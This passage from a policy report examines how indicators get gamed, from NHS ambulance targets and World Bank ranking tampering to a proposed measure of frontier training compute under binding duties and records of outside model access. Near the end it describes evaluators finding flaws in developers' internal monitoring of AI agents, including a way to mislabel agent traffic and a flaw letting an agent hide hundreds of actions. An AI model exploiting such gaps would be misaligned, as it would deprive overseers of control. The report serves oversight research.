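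Patient surveys give a better idea of how much of the reported improvement was real. Hospitals had a separate target to see emergency patients within four hours, and by 2004–05 they reported meeting it for 96% of patients. Only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly, but this was up from 69% two years earlier. The service had improved, though by less than the official figures alone implied.

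Some of the harm was to care that the targets did not measure. One major hospital met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood also cite research that found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of hospitals' adult critical care.

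Nobody knows how many trusts cheated, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood's range of 7% to 33% comes from scattered inspections of different targets. The comparison with Wales and Scotland was not a randomised trial, and English managers risked their jobs as well as their reputations. Faster ambulance responses also don't prove that more lives were saved. Researchers in Scotland estimated that survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital would rise from 6% to between 8% and 10% if crews arrived within eight or five minutes, but the star ratings did not measure whether more patients survived.

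England had good reason to use public pressure. Bevan and Hamblin describe a controlled experiment on 24 Wisconsin hospitals, where those whose results were reported publicly made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received a private report or none. They infer that a measure nobody has an incentive to game would probably not be taken seriously, so safeguards against gaming have to be part of the design. England neglected those safeguards. Between April 2005 and July 2006, control room staff in Wiltshire changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls, although inspectors had already identified the trust as one of the worst offenders.

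### Doing Business

Ambulance trusts supplied the data on which the government judged them. The World Bank's Doing Business index seemed to avoid this problem because the Bank's own staff scored the countries. The index covered regulations for local firms in 190 economies, and scores depended largely on legal requirements, such as the procedures and time for starting a company. It used 41 indicators and about 490,000 data points a year, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

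*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), by Machen, Jones and colleagues at the law firm WilmerHale, reconstructs what happened to those data. The World Bank requested the investigation. In October 2017, the 2018 edition was ready to print with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in which China was an important participant.

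Staff first simulated adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Then they considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have helped other countries too. In the end, a small group searched for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them. Experts disagreed about one, which depended on how to interpret a Chinese law on secured loans. The changes added nearly one point to China's score and moved China up seven places, back to 78th.

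Machen and colleagues attribute the pressure to aides of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. They found no proof that Kim directly ordered illegitimate changes. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators also found that a senior official had staff alter the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan as the most improved country, and had them withhold credit for three Azerbaijani reforms. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports corrected results that returned China to 85th, removed Saudi Arabia from the top of the list of improvers and put Azerbaijan among the top ten.

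The internal audit interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done so. The Bank's safeguard was a three-level review of every entry. Staff skipped it for 37% of entries in the draft of the 2018 edition but for only one of 2,221 in the draft of the 2020 edition. All nine known irregularities came after the drafts had circulated within the Bank, and five passed the three-level review. Near-perfect compliance with the review was little evidence that the data were sound, because the pressure came from people senior to the reviewers.

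The World Bank also sold advice to governments, some of it on the conditions behind the indicators. Machen and colleagues warn that these sales could look like payment for a better rank. The Bank discontinued the Doing Business report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). The audit found that 9 of 112 late changes over three editions lacked sufficient documented reasons, so the known tampering was small in volume. But Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, says in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he was right to worry about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

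Even if Doing Business had been scored honestly, it would not have matched what firms experienced. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index with the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which ask firms about their experience. They used three roughly comparable measures: the time needed to get a construction permit, to get an operating licence and to import goods. The legally required times were a poor guide to the times firms reported. They argue that where rules are strict and enforcement is weak, firms make deals with officials instead of following the rules, so one firm may get its permit quickly while another waits for months. The surveys can't measure how long a permit takes for firms that gave up on getting one. Even so, the comparison suggests that an AI indicator could mislead if it measures what a law requires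 of developers without checking how officials apply it.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index also gave countries much of their credit for what they had on paper. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on 140 questions, many of them about whether a country had a particular plan, law or facility. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, but both then suffered very high death tolls from COVID-19.

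Early studies of how the Global Health Security Index performed in the coronavirus pandemic were highly critical. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) concluded that the scores did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had responded. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) found that the index predicted the burden of the disease in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring countries reporting more of it.

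Reported deaths are a poor basis for this comparison. Countries with good laboratories and death registers score well on the index and also record more of their deaths, just as a hospital with a good reporting system can appear more dangerous than one where nobody reports anything. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed older people at far higher rates.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
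|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 200 | 50 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 100% | 25% |
| Actual deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths expected from its age profile | 250 | 100 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

On reported deaths, the high-scoring country did four times worse than the other country. After correcting for unrecorded deaths, the two did the same, and after also correcting for age, the high-scoring country did two and a half times better.

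Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections with real data in 2023, in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) by the number its age structure would predict. After they adjusted for national income, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality, which reverses the early finding. The result is uncertain because it did not hold with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, and because some members of the team had worked on the index.

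*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a larger study in *The Lancet*, covered 177 countries and also adjusted for age and under-reporting. It found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. The adjustments therefore undermine the claim that prepared countries did worse, but they do not establish that the index predicted success. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so their estimates depend heavily on modelling, and these countries often have the lowest scores. COVID-19 was also a single pandemic, while the index was supposed to measure readiness for many kinds of outbreak.

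### What can be tested in advance

Protecting an indicator against one of these weaknesses may not protect it against the others. An independent scorer would have stopped ambulance staff from correcting their own times, but Doing Business had a scorer separate from the countries it ranked, and the problem came from the scorer's own managers. Honest, independent measurement would not have saved anyone in CAST, because the readings were already accurate and the theory behind them was wrong.

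A wrong causal theory is the hardest weakness to detect without an experiment on the outcome itself. Such experiments need far more subjects when the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 3% and 7.7%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 360 patients in each group. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 38,000. There are at most a few dozen frontier AI developers, far too few for such a trial. Testing an indicator against smaller harms could also mislead, since CAST's patients showed no increase in non-fatal problems that would have warned of the deaths.

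Gaming is easier to anticipate than to measure. Before attaching any reward to a figure, a regulator can ask several organisations to classify the same cases and see how far they disagree. In England, this would probably have exposed the loose definition of a life-threatening call before it affected anyone's rating. The regulator can also set up random audits and an independent survey at the start, to establish a baseline before people have a reason to cheat. The test for a spike has to wait until the target is in force, and it needs thousands of observations, so a few AI models just below a legal threshold would not produce a convincing spike.

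Anyone with an index's data can calculate how much a senior official could gain by pressuring the scoring team, even though nobody can predict when that will happen. In Doing Business, less than one point made a difference of seven places in the ranking. An index whose countries or companies have such close scores should publish broad bands or ranges instead of exact ranks. Machen and colleagues recommend routine outside audits and giving researchers the underlying data after each edition. Who pays the scorer is also known from the start, and a field experiment in Gujarat tested whether changing who pays environmental auditors makes their reports more accurate.

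Researchers can sometimes check whether an indicator matches the outcome before anyone relies on it. The Enterprise Surveys were available while governments were still competing for Doing Business rankings, and an AI regulator could similarly ask evaluators and company staff whether a written duty had changed what they did. For rare events, the most useful precaution is to specify in advance the outcome that would count as success, the period, and the adjustments. The publishers of the Global Health Security Index could have stated in 2019 that they expected higher scores to go with fewer excess deaths after adjustment for age. That would have settled which deaths to count, though researchers would still have had to debate how to estimate them.

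## Estimating the share of frontier training compute under binding duties

No government appears to publish the share of frontier training compute under binding duties, although it looks the most like an official statistic of the four proposed indicators, with a numerator, a denominator and a unit. Any estimate depends heavily on the definitions of frontier model, training and duty.

### The formula and an example

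For any type of duty, the share is:

*S* = (Σ *c*_i × *b*_i) / (Σ *c*_i)

Here *c*_i is the compute used to train model *i*, and *b*_i is 1 if an enforceable duty of that type applies before the developer releases or uses the model, and 0 otherwise. Both sums cover every frontier model from the period, whether or not the public knows about it.

A single share would hide how much duties differ in strength. The weakest duty considered here is to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and limits severe risks. A stronger duty requires the developer to report to a public authority before release, and the strongest requires it to wait for the authority's approval. The example below has three developers with one model each.

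| Developer | Training compute | Must publish | Must report | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| Second | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| **Share of compute** | | **90%** | **40%** | **0%** |

If a fourth developer has a run of 10 × 10^26 FLOP that nobody outside the company knows about and no duty covers, total compute doubles. The true shares are then 45% and 20%, while the published figures remain 90% and 40%. More generally, if hidden and uncovered runs amount to *h* times the known compute, the true share is the published share divided by 1 + *h*. A count of models would be less distorted, because the proportion that must publish would fall only from two in three to two in four. Weighting by compute makes the indicator most sensitive to the runs that outsiders would most want to know about,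 which may be the hardest to find.

### Choices that move the figure

The hidden run changed the facts being measured. The next table shows that the same three runs can also give quite different estimated shares when only the method or the timing changes.

| Change to the example | Publish | Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% |
| The frontier starts at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 100% | 44% |
| The first developer's run belongs to the previous year | 80% | 80% |
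| The third developer adds 3 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training, and it counts | 69% | 31% |
| Duties apply only on release, and the first developer keeps its model in-house | 40% | 40% |

The frontier cut-off can be a fixed number of operations or a fraction of the largest run. With a fixed cut-off of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American laws, coverage is nearly complete by construction, because the denominator excludes any model too small for the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counts models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which avoids this circularity but makes the cut-off rise as the largest run grows. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off would be 5 × 10^25, and some frontier models would be too small for the American laws. Once the largest run reached 10^27, every frontier model would pass the compute test in those laws without any amendment. At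 the fourfold annual growth reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, this would take six months.

The choice of period affects the estimate because there are few frontier runs. In the table, the reporting share doubles when one run moves into the previous year. Averaging over two years helps less than it might seem, because with compute growing fourfold a year, the second year accounts for 80% of the two-year total.

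Whether to count post-training is more disputed. Developers first put a model through pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, and then improve it with further training, called post-training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, which is the stage that existing scaling laws (the measured relationships between compute and performance) describe. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the largest ordinary case they knew of added 14%. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators who counted fine-tuning would have to keep updating their measurements.

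The second of those reasons has weakened. In a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches models to work through problems in steps, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every five months, it overtakes pre-training in less than ten months. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training uses most of a developer's budget, but a statistic that excludes reasoning training could miss a large part of the total. Counting both stages is now the better choice, even though the figures are harder to obtain.

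The last row of the table concerns when a duty begins. A law can attach duties to training, to a developer's own use of the model, or to release. Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the duty begins at release, the model's compute counts in the denominator but not the numerator during those months, and a model that is never released is never covered. Counting these models as uncovered is useful in an indicator of risk, because a model can cause serious harm inside the company that built it.

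### What the law requires in December 2026

The next table classifies the main laws by their position at the end of December 2026, based on their texts as of early October.

| Law | Which models or developers | In force | Strongest duty before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the European Commission designates | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
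| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | From 1 January 2027 | Publish | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks due from 2028 | Publish | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
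| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems of at least 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | Since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Report, though not clearly before release | 30 million won |
| China's generative AI rules | Services that can influence public opinion, of any size | Since August 2023 | Approval, in practice | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
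| US federal law | None | None since January 2025 | None | None |

The EU has the lowest compute threshold, and a model that crosses it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Under the procedure summarized in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since a frontier run takes months, this notice should normally arrive before release, so the table classes the Act as a reporting duty. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

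The Act's most demanding rules don't fit well into the three levels. Providers above the threshold must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. These duties probably matter more than the notice, which mainly establishes that a model is large. But providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Act adds nothing to the approval share.

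California's SB 53 is mainly a publication law. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover risks from internal use as well as the decision to release. For each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can comply by publishing at the moment of release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries aren't tied to a release date, though a generous classifier might count them as reporting before release. The law takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure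 Law* (2025), and the maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

Under the revenue test, a new company with wealthy investors could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a safety framework, as long as its revenue was less than $500 million a year. It would still have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

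New York and Illinois use the same definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's first signature to December 2025 and the final amendment to March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the act delays the safety framework and an annual independent audit until 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states.

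When New York and Illinois join California, a policy count rises from one to three. The publication share barely changes, because the two new laws cover largely the same models from the same companies. In this respect, the compute share is clearly the better measure.

The same two laws also contain a duty that is easy to misclassify. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about what the model can do, even though the requirement to file it resembles a licence. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed between its chambers has a similar rule, with a penalty of $1,000 for each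 day without a filing. Counting these statements as reports before release could raise the reporting share to nearly the level of the publication share, although regulators would have gained only ownership and contact details.

South Korea's act requires operators of very large systems to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is only about $20,000. Elsewhere among the middle powers, binding rules for model developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only 22% of the provisions it examined are in binding law, and that none of the non-EU jurisdictions in its sample imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

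China comes closest to requiring approval. Its interim measures on generative AI require providers of services that are open to the public and can influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This is formally a registration, but in practice officials test the model and companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch. The tests mostly cover prohibited political content, discrimination and similar harms, and the measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Counting this as approval is reasonable if the indicator measures the power to stop a release, but it would mislead readers who took the approval share to mean that someone had checked for catastrophic risks.

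The United States had a federal reporting duty for about fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The American contribution to the reporting share would have dropped to zero that day. A cumulative count of AI policies would not have shown the drop, because such a count never falls.

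### What public estimates of compute can support

The legal half of the calculation takes some judgement, but the texts are public. The compute half is harder. For models whose developers publish enough detail, a standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data). Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which gives:

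6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, also from 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's model would be above the EU threshold but below the American ones, and DeepSeek's would be below all of them.

The method fails for closed models, whose developers usually publish neither number. Epoch AI, which maintains the main public database of training compute, estimates their compute from other evidence, such as the number of chips a company is known to own and how long it used them. It estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers have not made comparable figures available for the leading closed models of 2026, so any total for that year would depend largely on guesses about the biggest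 runs.

Even published estimates of training compute may not match the legal definitions. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but excludes compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models). The EU includes synthetic data, whereas California's SB 53 mentions only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for ordinary training and another 0.225 × 10^26 for synthetic data would total about 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's method, but would probably stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reported that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when it was published.

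Errors in the compute estimates affect some shares more than others. If the first developer in the example had used anywhere from half to twice its estimated compute, the publication share would be between 87% and 93%, but the reporting share would be between 27% and 53%. Rough estimates may be good enough when a law covers nearly every developer, but not when it covers only some of the largest ones.

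A point estimate for 2026 is therefore not possible, but the next table shows what different assumptions would imply. It divides all training compute in models above 10^26 FLOP into four groups, using assumed percentages chosen to give one favourable and one unfavourable case.

| Where the compute went | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Large American developers, in models available in the EU | 85% | 45% |
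| Large American developers, in models kept in-house or out of the EU | 5% | 25% |
| Chinese developers | 5% | 20% |
| Developers with low revenue, and secret projects | 5% | 10% |

California's SB 53 would cover the first two groups, giving a publication share of 70% to 90%. The EU's reporting duty would cover only the first group, giving a reporting share of 45% to 85%. The approval share would be zero if China's filing system is not counted and at most 5% to 20% if it is. These estimates assume that SB 53 does not apply to Chinese developers, although its definitions don't exclude foreign companies. A large secret project could push the true figures below these ranges.

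The ranges are good enough to rank the duties by how much compute they cover. Under both sets of assumptions, most frontier compute is subject to a publication duty, a smaller and much less certain share to a reporting duty, and little or none to an approval requirement. But the ranges can't show whether coverage rose or fell by ten points in a year, and an indicator is normally meant to track changes like that.

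Governments could supply much of the missing evidence with little effort. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include a model's training compute, even though the law depends on that number. The European Commission should learn from notifications which models exceed its threshold, and Illinois will have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. If regulators published a total for each year, without naming companies, outsiders could at least check their denominators. California may also move in this direction, because from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

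### What carbon pricing shows about coverage

Climate policy has a well-established statistic of the same form, the share of global greenhouse gas emissions covered by a carbon price. In its 2024 report on carbon pricing, the World Bank found that carbon taxes and emissions trading covered about 24% of emissions. But less than 1% of emissions faced a price at or above the range an international commission had recommended for keeping warming well below 2°C. Coverage rose to about 28% in the 2025 report, largely because China extended its trading scheme to steel, cement and aluminium.

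A country that taxes 60% of its emissions at $2 a tonne has an average price of $1.20 a tonne across all its emissions. A country that taxes 20% at $50 averages $10. The first has three times the coverage but about an eighth of the incentive to cut emissions.

AI duties vary in the same way. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version of New York's law applied to models that cost more than $100 million in compute. A first fine in New York would therefore be less than 1% of the training cost of such a model. Yet a model subject to any of these laws counts as fully covered.

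The World Bank can report prices next to coverage because prices have a common unit. AI duties have no such unit, so separate shares for publishing, reporting and approval are necessary, though they are a crude substitute. Listing the maximum penalty and the number of enforcement actions beside each share would help, because a high maximum that no regulator has ever imposed may have less effect than a modest fine that companies expect to pay.

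### A filter and a weight

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter to select the models worth examining, and they don't claim that it measures danger. This makes their case stronger than critics sometimes allow.

A filter has to work before anyone knows what the model can do. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can measure capabilities only after training and user numbers only after release. Compute use also leaves evidence outside the company. One NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A cloud provider could confirm use on that scale without seeing the developer's trade secrets. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which reduces the risk to some extent.

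Once the filter has picked out a model, Heim and Koessler want evaluations to determine which safeguards it needs. They accept that some low-compute models will be dangerous and some high-compute models harmless. They also accept that other metrics, such as effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, would track risk more closely if regulators could measure them.

This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models a law should cover, but it gives less support to the coverage share, which uses compute as a weight. A compute threshold works if most dangerous models lie above it. Weighting by compute further requires that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP matter five times as much as one trained with 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and neither the scaling laws nor Heim and Koessler's argument establishes that. If both models could help someone build a biological weapon, leaving the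 smaller one uncovered could be as dangerous as leaving out the larger one, but it would lower the share by much less.

A practical approach is to publish the share of models covered next to the share of compute covered. In the example, publication duties cover 90% of compute but only 67% of models, which indicates that the uncovered developers are the small ones. Whether that is reassuring depends on how capable their models are.

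### How developers and governments could game the share

If the frontier cut-off equals the legal threshold, developers can avoid the law without lowering the published share. With both set at 10^26 FLOP, the compute for a model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. If nine models were covered and a tenth stopped just short of the threshold, coverage would appear to be 100%. Setting the cut-off well below the threshold, perhaps at a third of it, would make such models count in the denominator.

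Distillation is a less costly way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers mostly distill models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, so a regulator could rarely prove that a developer did it to avoid the threshold.

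If a developer keeps a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in-house and sells a student model trained with 0.5 × 10^26, European guidelines would attribute the compute of both to the student, for a total of 3.5 × 10^26 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission intends to follow them when it enforces the Act. SB 53's definition counts later modifications to an existing model but does not mention a teacher's compute, so a student trained from scratch would probably fall outside it. The developer would still need a framework for the teacher.

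Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an original definition of a frontier model that also covered models derived from one, if they had similar capabilities and their compute cost more than $5 million. The final amendment replaced that definition with California's. Sharing a definition makes compliance simpler, but New York's law now probably covers fewer of the models that people use.

The European method is a sensible way to decide whether each student model needs oversight, but using it to compile statistics would exaggerate coverage because it counts the teacher's compute once for each student. If the same teacher has three students of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, attributing its compute to each gives a total of 10.5 × 10^26, although the developer used only 4.5 × 10^26 for all four models. The denominator should therefore count the teacher once.

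The EU and state thresholds count both pre-training and post-training compute, so developers can't avoid them by shifting compute to post-training. That shift would distort an indicator that counted only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler advise. The law is less clear when one company modifies another's model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 has no equivalent threshold. Developers can also use a lot of compute to train and run reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that regulatory measures of compute leave this out entirely.

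None of these thresholds counts compute used for inference, the work a model does when it answers a request. A developer can get better results from a modest model without more training by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it tools such as web search and a programming environment. Caputo argues that the EU Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover this. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if progress no longer depends on enormous pre-training runs, which would make it harder for regulators to watch only a few known developers. His January 2025 essay relies partly on reports that pre-training was reaching its limits, though experts disagreed about those reports. Even if pre-training keeps growing, a fixed training-compute threshold will miss improvements that use no training compute. The Commission can partly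 compensate by designating models individually, if its staff notice them.

Regional release affects the EU figure most. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI Providers*, a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. It can avoid this and other duties by not selling there. Coverage calculated only among models available in the EU would stay at 100% even if the most powerful models remained outside, so the denominator has to be worldwide.

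Companies can also release the same model everywhere and comply differently in each place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports an argument that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a provider can keep the same expensive model everywhere while preparing full documentation for Europe and minimal disclosures elsewhere. Another scholar disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions costly. If the second view is right, European coverage also protects people outside Europe. Mandatory evaluations and safeguards would probably spread this way, but a requirement to notify the Commission would not.

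Governments can game the indicator by revising thresholds. A legislature that raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would release many developers from their duties, and if the frontier cut-off rose at the same time, the share would stay the same or even increase. But there are also legitimate reasons to change a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests raising it if models just above the line turn out to be safe, or if cheaper chips bring in small companies that can't bear the burden. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. After 27 months at that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take only 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds.

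Whoever maintains the indicator should keep calculating it with the old cut-off as well for several years after any change. If coverage is 95% under the new cut-off and 60% under the old one, readers can see that 35 percentage points come from the revision and ask the legislature to justify the change.

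## Records of outside access to frontier models

Binding duties can cover all of a developer's compute even if no one outside the company has ever examined any of its models. A record of outside examinations would show whether anyone has done so, but it has to distinguish a short trial through an ordinary customer account from months of work with internal records.

### What "tested by a third party" leaves out

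A tally of models tested by outsiders would count GPT-4, because outside evaluators tested an early version before OpenAI released the model in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, judging its risks reliably would also have required experiments on the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves. METR, which grew out of the team that ran those tests, called its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic informal and said it had no formal agreements on access.

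Such a tally omits who chose the examiner and who paid. Developers usually choose, and payment varies. Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's rules describes compensation in money or subsidised computing that never depends on favourable results. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to their models. Under either arrangement, a developer that dislikes a report can still choose a different examiner next time.

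It also omits how much access the developer gave. An examiner may get only the public interface, or may also get versions of the model without safeguards, raw records of its reasoning, internal documents and conversations with staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a case where the level of access made a large difference. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Changing a single software setting could mislabel an agent's traffic, so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only the public interface would have had almost no chance of finding it.

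Timing matters because developers keep changing a model until release, and findings about an early version may not apply to the one customers get. Duration matters too, but a count of examinations doesn't capture it. METR's pilot at Anthropic took three person-weeks, while an assessment that Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, agreed on with OpenAI in November 2026 assigns six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks.

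Finally, the developer may control what the public learns. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

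### An indicator built from the terms of access

A more informative indicator is the share of frontier releases that an outside body examined before deployment, at a stated depth, and on which it published findings that the developer had no power to veto:

*A*(*d*) = (Σ *e*_i(*d*) × *f*_i) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of frontier models released in the period. The term *e*_i(*d*) is 1 if an outside body examined model *i* before release with access of depth *d* or greater, and *f*_i is 1 if that body published its findings without needing the developer's consent. Otherwise each is 0. Four depths are probably enough:

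| Depth | What the examiner can use |
|---|---|
| Interface | The model as a customer would reach it |
| Model | Also versions without safeguards, and raw reasoning records |
| Records | Also internal documents, and answers from staff |
| Systems | Also live internal tools and code, with access close to an employee's |

The publication test needs a rule about redactions, because even a fully independent examiner should not publish instructions for breaking into a company. A reasonable rule would let the developer remove narrow categories of sensitive information, but never a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It would also let the examiner say what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.

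Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and outside bodies test eight. The examiners can publish freely on three, need permission for three, and don't disclose their terms for two. The share of models tested by a third party is 80%. The indicator, which counts only models whose examiners can publish freely, is between 30% and 50% at interface depth, depending on the two undisclosed cases. If only one of the eight examinations reached the developer's internal systems, and its terms are undisclosed, the share at systems depth is between 0% and 10%. Publishing both ends of the range gives developers with good terms a reason to disclose them.

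Reports should list who chose the examiner, who paid for the work and how long it took beside the share. Combining these into one score would require deciding, for example, how many extra weeks make up for a financial tie, and nobody has a good basis for setting such weights.

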